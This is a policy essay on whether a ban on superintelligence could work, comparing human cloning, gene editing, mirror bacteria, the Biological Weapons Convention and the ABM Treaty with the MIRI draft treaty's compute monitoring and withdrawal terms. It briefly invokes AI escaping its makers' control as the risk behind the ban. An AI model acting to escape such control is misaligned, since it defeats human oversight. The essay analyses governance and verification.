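Many other countries already had rules. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) reproduces a survey in which 96 of 106 countries had policies relevant to editing embryos, eggs or sperm. Most of those countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Apart from a third child from He's own experiment, no further births of edited children have been confirmed, so the norm survived, and the punishment probably strengthened it.

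Disapproval, guidelines and patchy law failed to prevent the first births of gene-edited babies, only six years after researchers first described CRISPR as an editing tool. Human cloning had by then gone more than two decades without a confirmed birth under much the same restraints. The difference is probably that editing was easy. He Jiankui added an injection to an ordinary IVF procedure and needed eight couples, whereas a cloner would have needed a technique that hardly worked in primates. Norms held back nearly everyone in both fields, but gene editing was easy enough that one defector could succeed.

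### Mirror bacteria

Some biologists are now trying to stop the creation of mirror bacteria, well before the technology exists. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and living things use only one of them. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

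In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread irreversibly through the environment. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells. They estimated that building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to build one and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror bacteria would be safe.

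The effort to prevent mirror life has two advantages over the effort to prevent gene-edited babies. First, building a whole mirror cell would take skilled teams years of expensive work, so funders can still stop it. Second, hardly anyone needs the finished organism. Individual mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, but chemists can already make small ones without a living cell.

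The hard part is deciding where a ban should begin. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that makes proteins, could produce useful drugs in quantity, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop before building one, while others think the danger is too remote to justify giving up the research. The cloning negotiators faced the same difficulty with embryos. So far, though, the dispute over mirror biology is mostly about how risky the research is, not whether it is wrong in itself, and evidence can change people's minds about risk.

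### Would AI researchers and the public support a ban?

The restraint on human cloning depended on near-unanimity among scientists. Most of those who could have done the work refused, and the few who wanted to try mostly lacked the skill. AI researchers are divided. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have signed the call for a prohibition, much as some scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells turned against the project. But many of the field's most capable people work for companies trying to build superintelligence. For now, professional disapproval would restrain very little in AI, because a researcher who produces a more powerful system can expect promotion, whereas He Jiankui lost his post and his standing among colleagues.

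Public opinion looks more favorable to a ban, judging by the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans. Few people want a cloned child, and few may want a superintelligent machine for its own sake. But while partial progress toward human cloning had no customers, each step toward superintelligence provides something people want, such as a better AI programmer or a cure for a disease, and an enormous industry has grown up to sell it.

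## Detecting violations: biological weapons after 1972 and AI chips today

Professional disapproval restrains scientists who need grants and colleagues, but a government can secretly provide both. The Soviet Union secretly funded and staffed a biological weapons program for nearly two decades after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Other governments could not prove it because the treaty gave them no right to inspect Soviet facilities. Advocates of a superintelligence ban propose much stricter verification, or checks that parties are keeping the agreement. Violations would also be easier to detect than those of the 1972 treaty, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity.

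### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the convention prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring any germ or toxin in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list forbidden germs. It also prohibits equipment designed to deliver such germs or toxins in war. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, Article II requires parties to destroy the weapons they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The convention does not expressly forbid use, but a later review conference concluded that use would also violate the treaty, since the user must first possess the weapon.

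This wording covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, so governments have never had to update a list. But it also makes the same flask of anthrax legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. An outsider can't tell whether the anthrax is legal without knowing how much there is and what it is for.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate to detect violations. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders had long treated on-site inspection as a cover for spying and would not have accepted it. Western officials also doubted that inspections would work, because a laboratory can keep a small seed culture and grow a stockpile from it when needed. The United States had already renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, so it gave up nothing more by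 signing a treaty it could not verify. Accepting a treaty without verification made sense as long as the Soviet leadership also thought the weapons were of little use.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In 1973, a year after signing the convention, its leaders secretly ordered a large expansion using new methods of genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The army kept its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that the program employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its peak in the late 1980s, roughly half of them at Biopreparat. They worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Alibek had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that was meant to produce about 300 tons of dry anthrax in less than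 a year if war came.

On April 2, 1979, an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. When the United States asked for an explanation the following March, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

The first defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. He described the network and its work on plague. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work. The visitors found no weapons, but they saw a chamber for testing explosions, which made little sense in a vaccine institute.

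Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, acknowledged the program in early 1992 and banned it by decree that April. In May he told a newspaper that military work had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Alibek left for the United States later that year and supplied most of what outsiders know about the program's size. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

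### Why nobody could settle the question sooner

Thirteen years passed between the accident and Yeltsin's admission. American satellites could photograph the army compound in Sverdlovsk, but a guarded site with animal pens and heavy ventilation could also have been a vaccine laboratory. Anthrax occurs naturally among livestock in the Urals, and people can catch it from contaminated meat. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and KGB officers had removed the hospital's records.

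The United States weakened its case in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger against germ weapons, argued that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings. He also found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988.

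Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples for 13 years, and the samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the army compound on the day of the release, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

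The secrecy misled people on the Soviet side too. Alibek wrote that until he toured American sites in December 1991 and saw otherwise, he believed the United States had also kept a hidden program. An inspectorate might have exposed the Soviet program and removed one of Soviet scientists' reasons for continuing it.

### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

After Yeltsin's admission, governments began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories, let inspectors briefly visit a random selection of them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefense laboratories, and the talks collapsed.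 Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, writes that governments still resist an inspectorate because they fear it would expose commercial secrets.

Iraq's experience suggests that the Americans were partly right. Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. After Iraq's defeat, UN inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have provided, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit it had made the agents. They succeeded largely by tracing purchases, which showed that Iraq had imported roughly 40 tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, much more than its hospitals could have used. Short visits to declared laboratories would probably have missed a hidden program, but checks on supplies could have given inspectors a reason to question Iraq.

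The anthrax letters sent in the United States in late 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, are a poor example of the harm caused by having no inspectorate, though Prior thinks they are a good one. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at an American defensive laboratory. The treaty allows such laboratories, and under none of the proposed inspection schemes would inspectors have watched one scientist there closely enough to stop him.

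Governments returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes the group's August 2026 session. The group decides by consensus. Most delegations broadly supported the draft report, but Iran and Russia had raised objections, and the United States questioned references to anything "legally-binding" on verification.

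By the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The verification part only sets out what later discussions might cover, so the convention will still have no inspectors even if delegates adopt the text. They may also abandon every agreed paragraph if they cannot agree on the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse if the last scheduled session, from December 7 to 11, ended without a result.

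### Did the ban fail?

On one view, the convention failed where it mattered most and mainly restrained countries that did not want biological weapons anyway. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, ran the largest germ weapons program in history while claiming to comply. South Africa, also a party, had a smaller secret program in the 1980s. Neither country faced any penalty under the treaty.

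The other verdict is that the convention kept most states from acquiring biological weapons. CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing the weapons from becoming widespread, as many commentators had feared they would. Trager adds that Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to possess them, and that scientists cannot admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without the treaty, but he thinks some leaders' readiness to terrorize their rivals and their own people suggests that the weapons would have been used more. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in a message to the working group's December session that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but that it offers no way to verify compliance.

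The second verdict is probably right about biological weapons, though the weapons' unreliability explains part of the treaty's apparent success. Almost every country is among the treaty's 189 parties, and a government that starts a program now has to hide it from its own scientists' colleagues as well as from foreign spies. The Soviet Union violated the treaty but never used its stockpile in a war, so the violation did not cause a global catastrophe.

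Advocates of a superintelligence ban think a single system built anywhere could kill everyone, so they would consider a treaty that restrained 188 countries and missed one a complete failure. They need a treaty that would have detected Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program.

### The checks in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, with commentary. The draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of its articles deal with how the United States and China, which would lead the coalition, could catch each other cheating.

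Parties to the treaty would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored facilities. Police and tax authorities would look for undeclared clusters in their own countries through sales records, interviews with technicians and sting operations. Foreign governments would use satellite images, electricity data and spies. The treaty text gives parties 120 days to find and move every covered cluster, but the detailed plan in the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. The longer period seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

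Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to the data center. Relatively few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly output so that no country could build a large stockpile and then leave.

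**Supervising large clusters.** Data centers would have on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. For a medium-sized training run, the developer would hand over its code and data for review, and one American inspector and one Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. Most of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite come from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, and American regulators station two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

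**Inspecting use.** The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and running existing models would remain legal. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could install slow connections that make large-scale training impractical. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Better monitoring devices built into the chips might replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect developing them to take two to five years. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

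**Monitoring researchers.** The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which satellites can't detect. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them.

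Biopreparat's history supports this last set of checks more than any other. Satellites and diplomacy had raised suspicions, but Pasechnik told the British what was inside the buildings. Such disclosures can also be slow to come. The program had tens of thousands of employees and ran for 16 years before anyone of his rank defected. Scher and colleagues expect people in a secret superintelligence project to come forward more readily because the project would endanger them and their families. That is reasonable if those people believe they are in danger, but a government would try to hire people who do not.

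The MIRI draft's rules for surprise inspections of suspected sites have a serious weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, agreed by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. The suspected country would also have to approve the individual inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, both powers would fall back on their own intelligence services, and ultimately on sabotage or military strikes, which the draft allows as a last resort.

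### Why a data center is easier to find than a germ laboratory

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that shows up in satellite images. Its owner must buy chips from a handful of suppliers and cannot grow more from a sample, as a biological weapons program can with a pathogen.

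A germ plant has none of these features. In 1999 and 2000 the Pentagon built a small one in Nevada from parts bought on the open market, to test how easily terrorists could do the same, and the purchases raised no alarm. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that early proposals for controls even considered breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce weapons. He also recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to banned weapons. The American accusation concerned nerve gas, not germs as Lewis says, but the American mistake still shows how hard it is to tell a building's purpose from a picture.

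Size makes a large difference, as estimates by Scher and colleagues show. The times below assume the training methods and chips of 2025.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the banned amount of training | Can satellites find it? | When parties should have it under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sometimes | Day 10 |
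| 100 | 4 months | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the most worrying because they are small enough to hide in an ordinary building and can complete a banned run in less than two weeks. But the limit is slightly below what some well-known models of 2025 needed, so a run that barely crossed it would not produce a superintelligence with known methods. A violator would have to go far beyond the limit, using many more chips or much more time, which would give investigators more chances to notice.

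Finding a data center still doesn't show what its owner is doing with it. Overhead images can't distinguish chips that answer customers' questions from chips that train a forbidden model, just as they can't distinguish a fermenter used for legitimate production from one used for weapons. But inspectors would know which sites to visit, an advantage they lack with biological weapons.

### What would erase the advantage

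Better algorithms would make violations harder to detect by reducing the number of chips they require. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 370 in three years, too few for a satellite to find. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers credit a single design, the transformer, with about two years' worth of progress.

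Distributed training would make violations harder to detect. A developer could split a training run among many small groups of chips in different places and connect them over the internet. If each group stayed below the limit of 16 H100s, it would look legal, and inspectors would have to discover that the groups were working together. The draft counts networked chips as one cluster and bans research on training methods that would make this practical, but enforcing either rule depends on detecting violations.

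An approach to AI that needs few chips would leave inspectors with no large stocks of chips to look for. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would fail if someone discovered such an approach, and that such a project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Like the West in 1979, inspectors would then be looking for a small laboratory that could be anywhere, with only informants to rely on.

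In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of the leading companies' research. If a legal model can do forbidden research, inspectors have to monitor what people ask it to do. This is much more intrusive than monitoring training, and Scher and colleagues are not sure it would work.

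These threats are why the draft restricts research as well as chips. A data center is easier to detect than a germ laboratory, but only with the current state of technology, which the ban has to preserve to remain verifiable. The threats also give governments that might want a ban a reason to act early, before more chips spread and the necessary clusters shrink.

### A skeptic and the advocates' answer

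James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, thinks that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. His objections also apply to a ban on superintelligence, though he does not discuss one. He argues that nuclear agreements became possible because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. There is no such shared fear of AI. China seems to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing, and it might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis also stresses that remote verification is difficult without consent, and that technical safeguards need political agreement from all sides.

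*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the advocates' general answer to such doubts. It argues that a government that understood the danger would have no motive to cheat, because building a superintelligence would be suicide. But a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction might try it anyway, so the treaty would need monitoring and, if necessary, military force. The page mistakenly cites biological weapons treaties among the precedents for verifying compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet weapons program is the best-known result of that omission.

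Lewis is right about consent, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is yet worried enough to accept their draft. His doubts about remote checks apply less to AI than to biological weapons, as long as training needs large data centers. The advocates' answer deals with leaders who are fully convinced of the danger and would hardly need inspectors. Verification matters for a government that is only half convinced and suspects its rival is even less convinced. Soviet officials could tell themselves that the Americans were cheating too, and nobody could show them otherwise. Mutual inspections of American and Chinese data centers could at least remove that excuse, though neither country has agreed to them.

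## Agreement between rival powers: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. Both countries were building these defenses, but neither had made them work well. Each side used satellites instead of inspectors to check on the other, and the treaty lasted thirty years. It is the older agreement closest to what advocates of a superintelligence ban want from the United States and China, because its parties were enemies and both thought the technology could decide a war between them.

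### Why a shield looked dangerous

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, coasts through space and releases a warhead that lands about half an hour after launch. A missile defense tracks the warhead by radar and fires an interceptor at it. The interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads because they could not steer precisely enough to hit their targets.

By the late 1960s each superpower could suffer a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker with its remaining missiles, so neither had much reason to strike first. A nationwide missile defense could change this, because a country that had one might destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and count on intercepting the few launched in return. The enemy, fearing this, would be tempted to fire early in a crisis and would also build more missiles to overwhelm the defense.

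US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put this argument to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967. Kosygin was indignant that anyone would object to a weapon meant to save lives. Five years later his government signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), whose preamble calls limits on defenses "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

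The simple calculation in the table shows why the size of a missile shield matters. It assumes that the attacker uses no decoys, the defender spreads its interceptors evenly over the incoming warheads, and each interceptor succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads arriving | Interceptors | Warheads that get through if every interceptor works | If each has a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
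| 1,000 (full attack) | 100 | 900 | 950 |
| 1,000 (full attack) | 200 | 800 | 900 |
| 100 (retaliation after a first strike) | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 (retaliation after a first strike) | 1,000 | 0 | About 0.1 |

In the last row, the defender can fire ten interceptors at each warhead, so each warhead has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of surviving, or about one in a thousand. A hundred interceptors are almost useless against a full attack even if they never miss, but a thousand mediocre ones could save a country that had already destroyed nine-tenths of its enemy's missiles. Each side therefore saw the other's missile defenses as preparation for an attack.

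### What each side had by 1972

The Soviet Union had 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow. The United States had none in service but was building a system called Safeguard to protect its missile silos in North Dakota and Montana. An amendment to stop Safeguard had failed in the Senate in August 1969 on a 50 to 50 vote.

The arms race that McNamara predicted had already begun. In 1970 the United States started deploying missiles that each carried several warheads, partly to overwhelm Soviet defenses. Stopping one missile with ten warheads could take ten interceptors even if none missed, and the missile cost much less than the interceptors.

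### The terms

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It prohibited each side from building a missile defense of its whole country or providing "a base for such a defense". Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per side. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow and the United States kept its site in North Dakota, though each could switch once to the other permitted type of location.

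Limiting the size of the sites mattered as much as limiting the number of interceptors. Each site had to fit within a circle 150 kilometers in radius, so a country with only a hundred warheads left could still retaliate against undefended cities.

The treaty limited radars in more detail than interceptors. The capital could have up to six radar complexes, each no more than three kilometers across. The missile field could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones. Any new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that it could not help defend the interior, according to a commentary published by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace academy. Large radars took years to build and were impossible to hide, whereas a factory could have produced extra interceptors quickly. Counting radars therefore let each side learn early if the other was preparing a national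 shield.

Article V, the preemptive part of the treaty, forbade the parties to develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. It also banned launchers that could reload rapidly. American negotiators took "develop" to begin with field testing, which satellites could observe, so laboratory research stayed legal. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, an attached understanding called Agreed Statement D obliged the parties to discuss specific limits if anyone later created defenses "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

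Each side used its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, to verify the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them. A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both governments, handled ambiguous cases and proposals for amendments, but it could not impose a ruling on either side.

### Why two enemies could accept it

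Neither side gave up a weapon that worked. An attacker could confuse an interceptor with cheap decoys or destroy the radars the system depended on. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defender's own interceptors, could also blind the radars. Safeguard cost about $6 billion. Its North Dakota site became fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. This fits Royse's rule that the less effective a weapon is, the more states restrict it.

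But the two governments would not have needed a treaty just because missile defenses were of little use, since each could have stopped building them on its own. Each feared that the other would continue and eventually succeed, so each had a reason to keep building a poor defense even if it disliked the expense. The treaty removed that reason for both.

Rough parity helped the two sides agree. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based missiles to the United States' 1,054, but the United States had more warheads and bombers. Neither would have frozen its defenses if it had been clearly weaker. On the day they signed the treaty, the two governments also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years. The two agreements supported each other, because a country can more comfortably go without missile defenses if the number of missiles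 aimed at it stays fixed.

However, the interim agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries kept adding more to each missile. The treaty's preamble expressed the hope that limiting defenses would curb the offensive arms race, but this happened only partly at best. Supporters of the treaty can reply that the number of warheads would have risen even further if both countries had built national missile defenses, which is likely but impossible to prove.

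### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory, so it broke the rule on early-warning radars. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain.

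The commission discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar for years without settling anything. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. Soviet planners had probably chosen the site because building farther north on permafrost would have cost more.

The case shows that satellites can detect violations well when the forbidden object is large. Americans found the radar before it operated, whereas it took a defector to expose the Soviet germ program. But detection alone did not make the Soviet government give up the radar, which it did only six years later, after a change in Soviet policy.

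### The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. Its researchers hoped to destroy missiles with lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Article V prohibited developing or testing this kind of system. In October 1985 the administration adopted a new interpretation of the treaty that would have allowed much of this testing.

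The new reading relied on Article II, which describes a missile defense as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Administration lawyers argued that Article V therefore covered only those three things, and that lasers fell under Agreed Statement D, which called for discussions but did not forbid development. Critics answered that the word "currently" showed the list was an example, and that Article V covered anything based in space. They read Statement D as dealing with new technology at the fixed land sites the treaty permitted.

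The critics had the better argument. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, agreed with them, and so did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the negotiating record. Congress restricted SDI to tests allowed under the older reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. Soviet leaders cared a great deal about the outcome. At a summit in Iceland in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered drastic cuts in nuclear arms if SDI stayed in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

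No country deployed a weapon in space to shoot down missiles while the treaty was in force, but the treaty was only part of the reason, because no country had a working one. An AI agreement based on training compute would need a provision like Statement D to cover training methods that nobody has thought of yet. Requiring the parties only to discuss new methods would risk the same dispute. Negotiators could avoid it by banning new methods until the parties agree to allow them, though that would be much harder to accept in an industry that changes its methods every year.

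### The American withdrawal and Golden Dome

Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. That party had to describe the events, but nobody could overrule its judgment. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the United States left on June 13, 2002. Bush said the treaty hindered defenses against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and American officials now worried more about countries such as North Korea, which had never been a party to the treaty.

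Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the American withdrawal a mistake but not a threat to Russia. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defenses and presented them as a response to the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not set off an immediate arms race, but Russia eventually reacted as McNamara had described in 1967.

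The missile defense system the United States then built in Alaska and California grew to 44 interceptors, fewer than the treaty had allowed at one site. The treaty would still have banned the system because it was meant to protect the whole country. President Trump's Golden Dome program, ordered in January 2025, is far more ambitious. Its most contentious element, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a vast constellation of weapons that does not yet exist.

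The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a first stage by 2028, using existing technology against small attacks and surprise strikes on American leaders. A second stage would follow by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would do everything Trump ordered. More than half a century after the ABM Treaty was signed, cost and doubtful performance are still the main obstacles to a national shield, but the treaty no longer prohibits one.

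### How a party could leave an AI agreement

A withdrawal clause makes a treaty easier to sign and to abandon. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed how eight arms and environmental agreements end, to see what an agreement limiting AI could borrow. These are the terms on which seven of them end.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
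| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, and only after a minimum term of about 14 years; one party's notice ended the treaty for all | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, though many parties do not recognize its withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after four years | Nobody |
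| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | One year, after three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year; a party at war stays bound until the war ends | Nobody |

(Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text requires three.) None of the agreements specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should lapse. Their terms for ending mostly cover a party that wants to leave early. A treaty based on the *Statement on Superintelligence* would have to cover both cases, because the Statement calls for a conditional prohibition.

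Finke proposes a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, including preparations for AI that escapes control and for catastrophic misuse. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A fixed term is easy to verify, but Finke warns that companies expecting the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. The 1899 balloon ban, which also had a five-year term, broke down when it came up for renewal.

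In the meantime, any party could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data center. The fastest such data center so far took about four months to build, so the members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

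The proposal protects members against outsiders better than it protects them against one another. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia had six months' notice and then years to watch the construction, since the first interceptor did not go into its silo in Alaska until 2004. A country leaving an AI agreement would already have its data centers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the largest could complete a banned training run within hours. The other members would therefore get little warning beyond the notice period.

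One remedy would be to keep inspecting a departing country's chips until its notice period ended. Finke also mentions a stronger arrangement, in which the parties jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. The four-month proposal assumes no such system exists.

If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave during its first fourteen years, and on disputes over withdrawals from the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties. Omitting the clause would suit a ban meant to prevent human extinction, since a right to leave for supreme national interests makes little sense if leaving endangers every nation. But the governments the ban most needs are those that doubt the danger, and they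 would hesitate to sign a treaty they could never leave. A great power could also stop complying even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause.

### The United States and China compared

The superpowers of 1972 were roughly equal, whereas Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a freeze, the United States would lose its lead and China would be fixed in second place, so each has a reason to object. Chinese suspicion of such limits predates AI, and Lawfare describes a view in China that the superpowers used nuclear arms control to restrain others. When China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050, and the ban preserved that gap. Asia Times notes that the United States and China today lack the similar nuclear arsenals and the verification that steadied the Cold War.

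A gap of seven months is much smaller than that one, and a limit would at least stop the leader from pulling further ahead. China is also not simply hostile to arms control. In *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, Mokry (2026) writes that China's first white paper on arms control in two decades covers AI and presents the country as wanting to shape the rules.

The American and Chinese governments now talk about AI risk, but they do not yet fear it in the way that led to the ABM Treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each believed that both would be less safe if both built missile defenses. If the United States and China both believed that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, their common interest would be even stronger. For now, American officials mostly describe Chinese AI as the danger and staying ahead of it as the remedy.

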